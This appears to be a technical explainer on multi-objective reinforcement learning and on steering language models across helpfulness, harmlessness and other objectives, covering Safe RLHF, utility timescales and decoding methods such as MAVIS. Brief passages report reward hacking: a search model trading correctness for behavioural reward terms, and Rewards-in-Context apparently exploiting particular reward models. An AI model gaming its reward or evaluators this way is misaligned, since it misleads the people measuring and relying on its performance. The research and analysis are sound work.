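Noise caused some of the other failures. An ordinary agent loses little by confusing two actions with similar values, but here a few lucky or unlucky trips can move an estimate across the threshold and change the whole policy. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, reduced this noise by gradually lowering the learning rate to zero. All 20 runs then settled on the same policy, taking the indirect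 route out and the direct route back, but it was still the wrong one.

Ding and colleagues then gave the agent a reward of −1 for each failure. The expected rewards collected before B now reflected the risk of the outward journey, and all 20 runs found the desired policy. But the fix stopped working when they added an intermediate stop to the direct route. Having the agent commit to a complete policy at the start of each run worked almost every time. That approach is practical only for tiny problems, since three actions in each of ten states give 59,049 deterministic policies.

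If the designer allows mixtures of policies, one mixture is better than any of the nine policies. Teleporting out and returning indirectly succeeds 85% of the time and takes 8.5. An agent that does this in 80% of its runs and takes the indirect route both ways in the other 20% succeeds in exactly 88% of its runs, with an average time of 11.2. Ordinary weighted training can find both policies because each is best for some choice of weights.

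### Putting one component strictly first

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) prove in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that value-based agents can learn a policy that maximises the first component and, among all the policies that do so, maximises the second. This is consistent with the failure in Space Traders. To maximise the chance of success, the agent must take the indirect route at B whatever happened earlier, so it can choose correctly from the values there. If the chance of success only has to meet a threshold, the right choice at B depends on the risk the agent took earlier.

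The theorem requires the agent to compare values with a small tolerance, smaller than the difference between any two actions. A larger tolerance does not limit the total loss to the same amount, because the agent can use it more than once. In Space Traders, an agent with a tolerance of 0.12 succeeds only 81% of the time, not at least 88%. At B, it accepts any action within 0.12 of certain success and takes the direct route. At A, Skalse and colleagues' version of Q-learning estimates the success value of each route as if the agent will return by the safest one. The direct route out therefore has a value of 0.9, which is also within the tolerance, so the agent takes it. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss in the first component is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ) for a tolerance τ, which is ten times the tolerance when γ = 0.9.

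The actor-critic version avoids this problem. It first maximises the first component, then uses the Lagrangian method to improve the second while keeping the first component's total for the whole policy close to its maximum.

Strict priority is useful when the designer wants as much safety as possible but doesn't know how much is achievable. A fixed limit might be impossible to meet, and the Lagrangian multiplier would then rise forever. But strict priority can sacrifice a lot of reward for a little safety. When Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with constrained methods on a grid with unsafe squares, their value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward. Their actor-critic agents were about as safe as most of the constrained methods and earned the most reward. In a test at a busy road junction, every method caused about as many collisions as a random agent.

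### Safe RLHF and its successors

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they want helpful answers but must limit harmful ones. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. *Safe RLHF* (2023) collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, and trains a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. It then trains the language model to maximise average reward while keeping average cost below a limit.

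The training follows the Lagrangian method and uses PPO to update the language model. The algorithm computes separate advantages for reward and cost, and raises or lowers λ based on a moving average of the cost model's scores. It divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't produce very large updates. At λ = 3, for example, reward has a weight of one quarter and cost a weight of three quarters.

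The training also penalises the model for straying far from the reference model, the unmodified language model it started from. *Safe RLHF* splits this penalty equally between the reward and the cost. If k is the penalty, the combined signal is

[ (r − k/2) − λ (c + k/2) ] / (1 + λ) = (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − k/2

so its strength stays the same however much λ changes. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same scheme for models that process both images and text.

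*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Safe RLHF lowered the cost scores and raised the reward scores of Alpaca-7B, a small language model. These scores came from learned models, so they don't show how much of the improvement people would notice.

Limiting the average cost still allows some very harmful responses. For example, 95 responses with a cost of −1 can offset five with a cost of 19 when the limit is 0. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that strengthen the limit. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high confidence that the model is safe, which guards against errors in estimating the average from limited data. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, so it can address rare but severe harm more directly. A third successor, SafeDPO (2025), replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

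*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. This can enforce a limit if the penalty applies only to the amount by which the policy's average violates the limit. In the two-step example, suppose the penalty is K for each unit the second component's average falls below 4. Always taking (10, 0) then scores 10 − 4K, and the even mixture scores 9. The even mixture is the best policy for any K above 0.25. Raising K further doesn't make the agent more cautious, whereas an ordinary penalty weight would push it to (8, 8).

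## Preferences that are not weighted sums

Many preferences, such as a limit on one component, cannot be expressed with fixed weights. Suppose an agent can choose among three guaranteed outcomes, (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), and the designer wants some of both components. Neither of the other outcomes beats (4, 4) on both components, so it is a reasonable compromise. But with weights w and 1 − w, the outcomes are worth 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so one of the other outcomes is always worth at least 5, and (4, 4) is never the best.

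A compromise worth (4, 4) is *unsupported* if tossing a coin between the two extremes gives (5, 5) on average, which is better on both components. A coverage set therefore leaves (4, 4) out, and scalarised training never produces it, whatever the weights. This matters if the designer would not accept the coin toss instead.

### Utility of a step, an episode or an average

A *utility function* u turns a list of component amounts into one number. Mertens and colleagues distinguish three places to apply it. In the table, r is the reward vector at one step and G is the list of component totals for one episode, or run.

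| Applied to | Quantity to maximise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | E[ Σₜ γᵗ u(rₜ) ] | Collisions, where many light bumps don't add up to one hard impact |
| Each episode | E[ u(G) ] | A patient who undergoes a treatment only once |
| The average over episodes | u( E[G] ) | A company that processes many videos a day and cares about average power use and delay |

For a weighted sum, all three give the same result. For other utilities, they can lead to different choices of policy. With u = min(G₁, G₂), for example, an outcome is only as good as its worse component. Suppose policy X yields (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance, and policy Y always yields (4, 4). X averages (5, 5), so the utility of its average is 5, compared with 4 for Y. But every episode of X leaves one component at zero, so its average utility per episode is 0, compared with 4 for Y. If the components are food deliveries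 to two villages, X is better if the villages can store food between runs, and otherwise Y is better.

The utility per step also depends on timing. If Y collects all 4 units of the first component and then all 4 of the second, one component is zero at every step, so each step has a utility of 0, although the whole episode has a utility of 4.

In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated taxi to serve two groups of passengers. The taxi consistently served both groups when they applied the utility to each episode. When they applied it to averages across episodes, the taxi served only one group per episode, and which group it served varied. In one situation, the taxi had already served the first group three times. The per-episode policy then switched to the second group, while the other policy kept serving the first.

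### What component values leave out

Component values are averages, so they cannot show how X and Y differ in a single episode. X has component values of 5 and 5, the same as a policy that yields (5, 5) in every episode. But X's utility per episode is 0, while that policy's is 5.

Learning how much each component varies is not enough either, because the average utility also depends on whether the components are high in the same episodes. Under X, each component is 10 in half the episodes and 0 in the rest, but the two are never high together, so the average utility is 0. If they varied independently, both would be 10 in a quarter of the episodes, and the average utility would be 2.5.

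For the utility of averages, the component values are enough to evaluate a whole policy, but the agent can't find the best policy by applying u to the values in each state. At the choice among the three outcomes, this gives 0, 4 and 0, so the agent takes (4, 4) and misses the average of (5, 5). Kim and colleagues point out that an action's contribution depends on the policy's overall averages, so their method calculates how often the agent should take each action in each state. The averages are linear in these frequencies, so if the utility has diminishing returns, the optimisation problem is convex and any local optimum is also a global optimum.

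### Repairs for single episodes

To maximise the utility of each episode, the agent must take into account the reward it has already collected. Suppose it arrives at the same choice with (6, 0). The possible totals are now (16, 0), (10, 4) and (6, 10), with utilities of 0, 4 and 6, so it should take (0, 10). Starting from (0, 0), it should take (4, 4). A policy that depends only on the current situation can't choose correctly in both cases, but adding the reward so far to the state lets it do so.

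The agent must also learn the value of the utility itself, because the component values remain averages even in the larger state. Kim and colleagues pay out the utility in instalments:

new reward = u(reward so far + r) − u(reward so far)

The instalments add up to u(G) if there is no discounting and u starts at zero. For example, going from (6, 0) to (6, 10) gives an instalment of 6. The instalments are single-number rewards, so ordinary methods can learn their value.

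A designer can keep the original components and add the instalments as a new one. All the values still refer to the same policy, and the new value measures what the agent is meant to maximise. When the utility is applied to each step's rewards separately, Mertens and colleagues note that successor features need only one extra feature, u(rₜ), with a weight of 1, and no record of past rewards. In both cases, the new value works for only one utility function, so replacing the minimum with a product would require learning another.

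Learning the distribution of returns avoids this restriction. The agent predicts how likely each combination of component totals is, and the designer can apply any utility to the predictions. Mertens and colleagues cite a 2024 version of successor features that does this for preferences about risk. The predictions have to cover the components jointly, as X shows. They also describe the current policy, which may not be the best one for a new utility.

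Varying the weights during an episode can also help. Alegre and colleagues prove that their option keyboard method can solve some classes of non-linear task that a coverage set cannot. For example, an agent might collect the first component for half the episode and the second for the rest. But varying the weights doesn't help with a single choice among three fixed outcomes, since no weights give (4, 4) the highest sum.

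### Toxic exposure on three timescales

Sometimes the designer cares about steps, episodes and averages at once. For example, a toxic substance can harm a worker through one large dose, a month of smaller doses or years of exposure. Mertens and colleagues modelled a firm that assigns three workers to three tasks each day for 30 days. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity times (1 − skill), plus noise. The workers' skills are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, and the tasks' toxicities are 70, 25 and 10.

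Each worker's utility follows an S-shaped curve that is close to 1 well below a limit, 0.5 at the limit and close to 0 well above it. The limit is 25 for a day and 400 for a month. The firm adds up the three workers' utilities. The researchers applied the monthly curve both to each month's total and to the average over many months. They trained one agent for each of the three timescales and a fourth on the product of the three utilities.

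The agent trained on daily doses kept the workers on tasks that suited their skills. The agent trained on monthly totals rotated them, which kept all three near 400 but sometimes broke the daily limit. The agent trained on averages rotated the two more skilled workers to protect them, at the third's expense. The combined agent put the third worker on the most toxic task even more often. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the firm needs more workers or better protection, a need it might miss if it looked only at daily doses or monthly totals.

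These schedules are weak evidence about which schedule is best on each timescale, because the agents used different learning algorithms and may not have found the best ones. The next table applies the published formulas to two fixed schedules, without the noise.

| Schedule | Daily doses | Monthly totals | Daily utility | Monthly utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers 1, 2 and 3 stay on tasks 1, 2 and 3 | 17.5, 10, 8 | 525, 300, 240 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
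| Worker 3 always does task 1, worker 1 task 2 and worker 2 task 3 | 6.25, 4, 56 | 188, 120, 1,680 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 7.9 |

(The product counts the monthly utility twice, because without noise every month equals the average.)

Keeping all three workers at the monthly limit gives a monthly utility of only 1.5, so the rotation was worse than either fixed schedule by its own measure. The combined agent would also have done better to leave everyone in place than to give the third worker the most toxic task every day. Sacrificing one worker scores well on monthly utility because the curve is nearly flat far above the limit, so further exposure there barely lowers utility. A firm that wants to protect every worker needs a different utility, such as the lowest of the three workers' utilities.

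The example still shows why one timescale is not enough. The first schedule keeps every worker within the daily limit but exposes worker 1 to 525 in a month. Kim and colleagues' method can handle two of the timescales together by applying one utility to each episode and another to the averages. They used it on a simulated walker that had learned to save energy by collapsing, and adding a second utility for safety prevented the collapsing.

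### Paying for a low score with a high one

A weighted sum also lets an agent make up for a very low score on one component with a high score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response has a 90% chance of beating a standard answer on each property, while another has a 99% chance on one and only 45% on the other.

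Reward models usually score responses on a log-odds scale. The first response gets 2.2 + 2.2 and the second 4.6 − 0.2, so both total 4.4. Wang and colleagues instead add up the logarithms of the probabilities:

u = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,standard)

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability. If the judgements are independent for a given response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every property. This probability is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second.

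In experiments, a small language model trained this way improved more on helpfulness and harmlessness together than one trained on the sum of the raw scores, according to a separate evaluator model. The method still sums the transformed scores, so it is compatible with reward decomposition. Each component value would predict a log-probability instead of a raw score.

### Rewards that depend on correctness

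*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a language model trained with the reward mentioned earlier, which adds behavioural terms to a score for correctness. The model answered questions by searching a collection of documents, and one behavioural term rewarded grounding, meaning that the retrieved text supported the answer. The model learned to sacrifice correctness for higher scores on the behavioural terms. Early in training, around step 500, it answered 26.8% of test questions correctly. By step 1,000, its reward had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%.

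Verma argues that changing the weights would only move the problem. The solution was to make the behavioural rewards conditional on correctness:

reward = F + F σ(F) × (weighted grounding − weighted penalties)

F measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1. The multiplier F σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Liu and colleagues gave their length reward only for correct answers and found that adjusting the weights then had more of the intended effect.

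A conditional reward, such as one given for grounding only when the answer is correct, is not a weighted sum of the original components. Suppose a model is correct in half its answers and grounded in half. If these are the same answers, it earns the grounding reward half the time, and if they are different answers, it never does. The separate values for correctness and grounding are the same in both cases, so the value of the conditional reward can't be computed from them.

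The designer can restore the decomposition by redefining the components. "Grounding multiplied by F σ(F)" can be its own component, with a weight the designer can change later. Same-policy values then add up exactly. But the new component's value is harder to interpret, because a low value could mean that the answers are ungrounded or that they are wrong. To distinguish the two, the designer can also learn a value for ordinary grounding and give it a weight of zero.

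The rule also means that a completely wrong answer incurs no penalty for excessive searching. If the penalties exceed the grounding reward by more than about 1.37, a perfect answer earns less than a completely wrong one. Verma warns that if nearly every answer is wrong, the model rarely receives the behavioural rewards and can't learn from them.

In Verma's comparisons, a model trained without the condition kept learning but did worse. A model rewarded only for correctness collapsed into excessive searching, so the behavioural rewards were useful. The size of the benefit is uncertain because two evaluations of the best later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%.

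### Is a single reward enough?

These examples are relevant to a dispute over whether a single reward can represent any goal. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and its abilities. They argue that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that a general solution will also cover special cases. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, a vector with one entry. They object that linear weights miss unsupported compromises, and that an agent which sees only the total can't prepare for a change of goals. They also consider separate rewards safer, because people can inspect and correct the trade-offs.

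*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the exact conditions under which a single reward suffices. If preferences meet four standard conditions of rational choice, the reward can be the change in utility at each step, as in the instalments above, though it may depend on the whole history. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth condition, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no such reward.

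A fixed utility for each episode meets the four conditions, so Silver and colleagues are right about this case, as long as the agent can remember what it has collected. A utility applied to averages can break independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option must not change which is better. With the minimum as utility, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both worth 0. Mixing each of them half and half with (0, 10) gives the first an average of (5, 5), which is worth 5, and leaves the second at 0. Limits on an average can also break independence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single reward excludes goals that people cannot compare.

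Vamplew and colleagues' practical argument holds even when all the conditions are met, because the designer must choose a utility before a single reward can represent it.

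## Separate value models for steering language models

Users of a language model want different trade-offs. One may want a full answer with few warnings, while another would accept a shorter answer that is less likely to cause harm. Safe RLHF and GDPO fix these trade-offs during training, so changing the weights on the objectives requires retraining. *Value-guided decoding* adjusts the choice of each word as the response is generated, without changing the language model's parameters. Separate networks, called value models, predict how the finished response will score on each objective, and the weighted sum of these predictions determines the adjustment. The user can therefore set new weights for every request.

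### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. A response ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Reward models score only the finished response, for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so the reward for every earlier token is zero. With no discounting, the component value of an unfinished response is the expected score of the finished response under a given policy for writing the rest.

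Steering by these scores alone could produce text that scores well but reads badly. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for straying from the reference model, π_ref:

maximise over π: E[ w·R(y) ] − η KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the finished response, R(y) is its list of scores, and w is the list of weights. A smaller η allows stronger steering.

For a single token, let Q(a) be the combined value of token a and p(a) its probability under the reference model. We want the probabilities π(a) that maximise

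Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − η Σ_a π(a) log( π(a) / p(a) )

Define new probabilities q(a) = p(a) exp(Q(a)/η) / Z, where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1. Substituting q into the objective turns it into

η log Z − η KL(π ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the best choice. The rule is therefore to multiply each of the reference model's token probabilities by exp(combined value / η) and rescale.

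Suppose a user asks a risky question, and the reference model starts its answer with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time. The values for helpfulness and harmlessness are (0.8, 0.2) for "Sure" and (0.1, 0.9) for "Sorry", and η is 0.1. With equal weights, both tokens have a combined value of 0.5 and the probabilities stay the same. If the user raises the weight on harmlessness to 0.7, the combined values become 0.38 and 0.66. The odds of "Sorry" over "Sure" grow by a factor of exp(2.8), or about 16, and the probability of "Sorry" rises from 20% to 80%.

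The rule gives the best policy only if the values account for how the same steering will affect later tokens. Values that assume the reference model will write the rest without steering are easier to learn, but they undervalue an opening that leads to an excellent response if steering continues and a poor one if it stops.

### How MAVIS trains and uses its value models

Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *MAVIS*, which they revised in 2026, start from these reference-model values and improve them in rounds. Each objective has its own value model, which goes through the rounds separately:

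```
for every objective m
    policy = the reference model
    repeat for one to four rounds
        write branching continuations of many prompts with the policy
        score each finished response with reward model m, minus
            a penalty for straying from the reference model
        train V_m to predict the average score that follows
            each unfinished response
        policy = the reference model steered by V_m alone

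to write a response with weights w
    repeat until the response ends
        take the 40 likeliest tokens under the reference model
        multiply each probability by exp(β Σ_m w_m V_m(text + token))
        rescale the probabilities and draw the next token
```

Here β corresponds to 1/η. Branching helps because the reward arrives only at the end, and one finished response is weak evidence of the quality of its first few words. In most first rounds, the program grew four branches from each prompt and split each branch in two at up to four later points, giving up to 64 finished responses per prompt. The target for an early branch is an average over all the finished responses that grew from it. The program varied the distance between splits to train the value model on unfinished responses of many lengths.

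All the objectives can share the first round's text, because the reference model wrote it and only the scores differ. In later rounds each objective needs its own text, since a policy steered towards humour writes differently from one steered towards harmlessness. Carleton and colleagues prove that each round improves the penalised value for its objective if the value estimates are exact. By the end, though, each objective's value model estimates value as if the rest of the text will be steered only towards that objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

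### What the tests of MAVIS found

The reference models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and each value model started from TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion. Carleton and colleagues used one dataset of requests to an assistant and another of online posts to summarise. They also steered Alpaca-7B on a dataset about safety. The table compares the average reward model scores of MAVIS and ordinary fine-tuning by PPO when each method pursues a single objective.

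| Objective | MAVIS, 7B | PPO, 7B | MAVIS, 13B | PPO, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.31 | 2.10 | 2.54 | 2.45 |
| Harmlessness | 2.66 | 2.46 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| Humour | 2.38 | 2.36 | 2.47 | 2.48 |
| Summary quality | 1.75 | 1.59 | 1.63 | 1.56 |
| Faithfulness to the post | −0.35 | −0.54 | −0.30 | −0.27 |

MAVIS scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny. It also moved further from the reference model than PPO did in four of them, including summary quality at both sizes, so part of the gain there may come from stronger steering. These results show that small value models can replace fine-tuning for one objective, but they don't test whether the values can be added together.

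Carleton and colleagues report that, in tests with several objectives on the assistant data, MAVIS matched or exceeded models trained separately for each weighting. It also clearly beat two methods that save computation by combining one fine-tuned model per objective. They also compressed the value models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour into one network with three outputs. Steering with this network earned a higher weighted reward than rewarded soups, one of those two methods, under five of six weightings. With nearly equal weights, the network scored 0.95 and rewarded soups scored 0.79.

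The same reward models supplied the training signal and the test scores, so a method could score well by exploiting their mistakes. As a separate check, a larger language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, compared pairs of responses to 100 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. MAVIS lost to MOODPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, winning 35.5% of the comparisons. MOODPO trains a single language model on comparisons between the model's own responses, with the weights given in the prompt.

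For the two summarisation objectives with the 13-billion-parameter model, collecting data and training the value models for MAVIS took about 19.3 GPU hours, compared with just under 17 for training the PPO models it replaces.

Using a separate value model also adds computation for every token. Carleton and colleagues estimate from the model sizes that the computation stays fairly close to that of running one language model, but this depends on how a program scores the candidates. Passing 40 candidate tokens through a 1.1-billion-parameter value model takes roughly six times as much arithmetic as one step of a 7-billion-parameter language model. A graphics processor can handle the candidates in parallel, so the delay grows much less than the arithmetic.

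The tests varied β as well as the weights. With the 7-billion-parameter model, β ranged from 8 to 13 across the mixed weightings on the assistant data. A user who changes only the weights may therefore get somewhat worse results than those published.

The test models are small and old (Llama 2 dates from 2023), and the published settings limit assistant responses to 128 tokens and summaries to 48. Current models write far longer responses, often with long reasoning before the answer, so a value model would have to predict much further ahead. It is also unclear whether a value model with about a billion parameters could evaluate partial responses from a much more capable model.

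### Adding values that assume different futures

For any unfinished response s, the derivation above also gives the exact value of the best steered policy. The best achievable objective for one token is η log Z, and Z is an average over the next tokens. Applying this repeatedly, from the end of the response back to s, gives

V_w(s) = η log E[ exp( w·R(y) / η ) ]

where the average is over all the ways the reference model might finish s. The value for objective i alone, V_i(s), has R_i(y) in place of w·R(y).

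*Hölder's inequality* shows what happens when we add these separate values. For positive random quantities X_i and non-negative weights that add up to 1, it says that

E[ Π_i X_i^(w_i) ] ≤ Π_i E[X_i]^(w_i)

Setting X_i = exp(R_i(y)/η), taking logarithms and multiplying by η gives

V_w(s) ≤ Σ_i w_i V_i(s)

The sum of separately optimised values is therefore never lower than V_w(s), and it is higher unless the objectives' scores differ by the same amount for every possible ending. Values that all assume the reference model add exactly, but their sum is the value of the unsteered model, which is never higher than V_w(s).

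In an example with η = 0.1 and equal weights, a response can begin in one of three ways. Opening A leads to two equally likely endings, one helpful but harmful, with scores (1, 0), and the other harmless but useless, with scores (0, 1). Opening B always leads to (0.7, 0.7). Opening C leads to (1, 1) one time in ten and otherwise to (0, 0).

| Opening | Sum of reference-model values | Sum of separately optimised values | Correct value |
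|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

For A, the helpfulness value is calculated as if steering will select the helpful ending. That ending scores 1, and the penalty for making it certain is 0.1 × log 2, or 0.07, so the value is 0.93. The harmlessness value is calculated the same way for the other ending, so it is also 0.93. Their weighted sum is 0.93, but every response that begins with A is worth 0.50.

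If A and B are the only options and equally likely under the reference model, steering by this sum chooses A 91% of the time, compared with 12% under the correct values. The mistake becomes apparent only at the next token, when the response has already begun with A. The same error made the agent stay put between two goals. A length limit stops a language model from waiting forever, but the model can still favour openings that don't commit it to any particular response.

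Reference-model values rank A and B correctly but wrongly place C far below B, because the unsteered model would usually finish C badly, even though steering could reach the good ending with a penalty of only 0.23. The separately optimised values rank C correctly because the same ending is best under both objectives.

MAVIS adds separately optimised values, so it can make the error with A. Its values differ slightly from V_i because the training penalty is much weaker than the steering strength implies. For the 7-billion-parameter model on the assistant data, training used a penalty coefficient of at most 0.02, while a β of 10 corresponds to an η of 0.1. With a coefficient of 0.02, the sum for A would be about 0.99 instead of 0.93.

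The good results at mixed weights suggest that such cases didn't dominate the tests. An overestimate affects the choice only if it is larger for some tokens than for others, because adding the same amount to every candidate's value leaves the probabilities unchanged. Weaker steering also reduces the problem. At η = 1, the sum for A is 0.62, so B is correctly ahead.

#### Published corrections

Researchers in robot control had already encountered this error. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) averages the values of two policies, each trained on its own reward plus a bonus for randomness. It proves a limit on how much this average overestimates the best possible value for the combined reward, and the limit is smaller when the two policies disagree less. Policies that act more randomly tend to disagree less, so the average of their values tends to be more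 accurate.

*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* goes further and learns the overestimate so that the agent can subtract it. The method was designed for the same kind of control problem, but the algebra also works with a reference model. For two objectives with weights b and 1 − b, the correction for a token that leads to state s′ is

C = −η log Σ_a π₁(a | s′)^b π₂(a | s′)^(1−b) exp( −C(s′, a) / η )

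Here π₁ and π₂ are the policies steered towards each objective alone, and C(s′, a) is the correction for the following token. If the policies always agree, the sum is 1 and the correction is zero. After opening A, they choose opposite endings almost every time. The sum is then about 0.0135, the correction is 0.43, and subtracting it from 0.93 gives the right answer of 0.50. But the correction depends on the weights, so a network has to learn it for every b, which gets much harder with more than two objectives.

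The same paper extends generalised policy improvement to policies of this kind. For language models, this would mean predicting every objective's score under each single-objective policy, without mixing predictions from different policies. The estimate for opening A would then be 0.43, which is a little too low but leaves B ahead. Another option is to train all the value models on text from one policy steered by their combined values. Their predictions would then add up exactly for that policy, but the models would need the objective weights as an input because changing the weights changes the policy.

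### Other ways to combine objectives

Several other methods let a user choose the weights after training. They differ in what they train and in how much work a new objective requires.

| Method | What it trains | How it applies the weights | To add an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVIS | One small value model per objective | Adds the values at every token | Train another value model |
| GenARM | One token-level reward model per objective | Adds the reward models' token scores | Train another reward model |
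| PARM | One reward model that takes the weights as input | Changes its input | Retrain the shared reward model |
| Multi-objective decoding | One fine-tuned language model per objective | Mixes the models' token probabilities | Fine-tune another language model |
| Rewarded soups | One fine-tuned language model per objective | Averages the models' parameters | Fine-tune another language model |
| Prompt conditioning | One language model that reads the weights | Changes the prompt | Usually retrain the model |

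GenARM and PARM keep the main language model frozen, as MAVIS does. Multi-objective decoding has to run every fine-tuned model for each token. Rewarded soups runs only the averaged model, so it generates text the fastest of these methods. But the models it averages must share an architecture and a starting point, and a program can't process requests with different weights in the same batch.

With exact training and the same candidate tokens, MAVIS and multi-objective decoding would write the same text and overestimate opening A equally. If each fine-tuned model is the best policy for its own objective, its token probabilities are proportional to p(a) exp(V_i/η). Multi-objective decoding raises these to the powers w_i and multiplies them together, which gives p(a) exp(Σ_i w_i V_i/η), the MAVIS rule with β = 1/η. Carleton and colleagues argue that mixing token probabilities can produce incoherent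 text when the models favour incompatible tokens, and that adding values avoids this. In one of their examples, multi-objective decoding fills the response with repeated statements that it doesn't understand the question. Since the ideal versions of the two methods are equivalent, the better results for MAVIS must come from how well each method approximates its ideal version.

Mixing probabilities in this way is exact when choosing between complete responses, since each response already has its final scores. The error appears when a program mixes the probabilities one token at a time, because it rescales them before the response is finished and its final scores are available.

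Prompt conditioning puts the weights in the prompt. This avoids adding separately optimised values, because a single policy learns what to do for each weighting. MAESTRO, a prompt-conditioning method from Lee and colleagues, also estimates a separate advantage for each objective during training. These estimates are all for the current policy under the current weights, so their weighted sum doesn't have the error that comes from adding separately optimised values.

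A new objective normally requires more training, but Lee and colleagues found that training on one pair of objectives partly transfers to another. They took a model trained on one pair and changed only its instructions to name a different pair. Its responses covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide as the untrained model's did with the same instructions. They also rescored existing responses with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but scores fell sharply for Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores rather than weights in the prompt. That method had apparently learned to score well on particular reward models rather than to produce the qualities they were meant to measure.

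In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) feed the weights into a late layer of the language model instead of into the prompt. They tested this on newer but still small models, Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Their published curves mostly show better trade-offs than PARM, rewarded soups and Rewards-in-Context, though rewarded soups did about equally well at trading off two measures of summary quality.

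### Raising the lowest score

Sometimes no one knows the right weights, but every objective has to do reasonably well. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, choose the weights automatically to favour whichever objectives are doing worst:

maximise over π: min over w of λ Σ_i w_i V_i(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here λ sets the strength of the steering, as 1/η did before. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the minimum puts weight on the objectives with the lowest expected scores. In practice, the language model generates several candidate blocks of text, and the value models score each one. The program finds the least favourable weights for these candidates, keeps the block with the highest weighted value, and repeats this for the next block. The value models run less often this way than if they scored every token.

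All the value models estimate value as if the reference model will write everything after the current block, so their values add up exactly. But these estimates leave out the steering of later blocks, so they can undervalue an opening like C.

As with the food deliveries to two villages, protecting the lowest *expected* score doesn't protect every outcome. If three equally likely blocks would score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the program keeps one of the first two, so the response scores zero on one objective. A designer who wants every response to be acceptable could instead keep the block with the highest minimum score.

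Son and colleagues report higher worst-case rewards and win rates than other methods across several datasets, with up to ten objectives. The method suits designers who can't decide on weights, but it gives users no direct way to prioritize one objective over another.

### Comparisons published in 2026

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a large gain over other decoding methods in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*. Their method, CAGE, treats the objectives as players in a game. Each player offers the language model an incentive for every candidate token, up to that token's weighted score, and the offer reduces the player's own payoff. CAGE looks for an equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing its offers, and then adjusts each token's probability by the total incentive offered for it.

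The main test used Alpaca-7B and 1,000 prompts in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. *Hypervolume* measures the size of the range of outcomes that a method's trade-offs beat, and the weighted score averages the reward scores using the requested weights.

| Method | Hypervolume | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE | 261.3 | 0.795 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 114.1 | 0.513 |
| GenARM | 110.7 | 0.506 |
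| PARM | 102.6 | 0.502 |

Reward models with 7 billion parameters could also steer a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, where CAGE reached a hypervolume of 356 and GenARM reached 262. This is some evidence that small models can steer a larger one, though the larger model is also old. On a test with three objectives, CAGE's advantage nearly vanished, with a hypervolume of 7.26 against GenARM's 7.17. CAGE's gains came mainly from trade-offs involving helpfulness.

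Chen and colleagues prove that the game's equilibrium maximises the usual weighted score with different penalties, although they present the game as an alternative to collapsing the objectives into one score. With J objectives, the penalty for straying from the reference model is J times as large, and a further penalty discourages making any candidate token much less likely. Some of CAGE's advantage could therefore come from how strongly it steers. The game also takes each objective's token scores as given, so it doesn't correct forecasts that assume incompatible endings.

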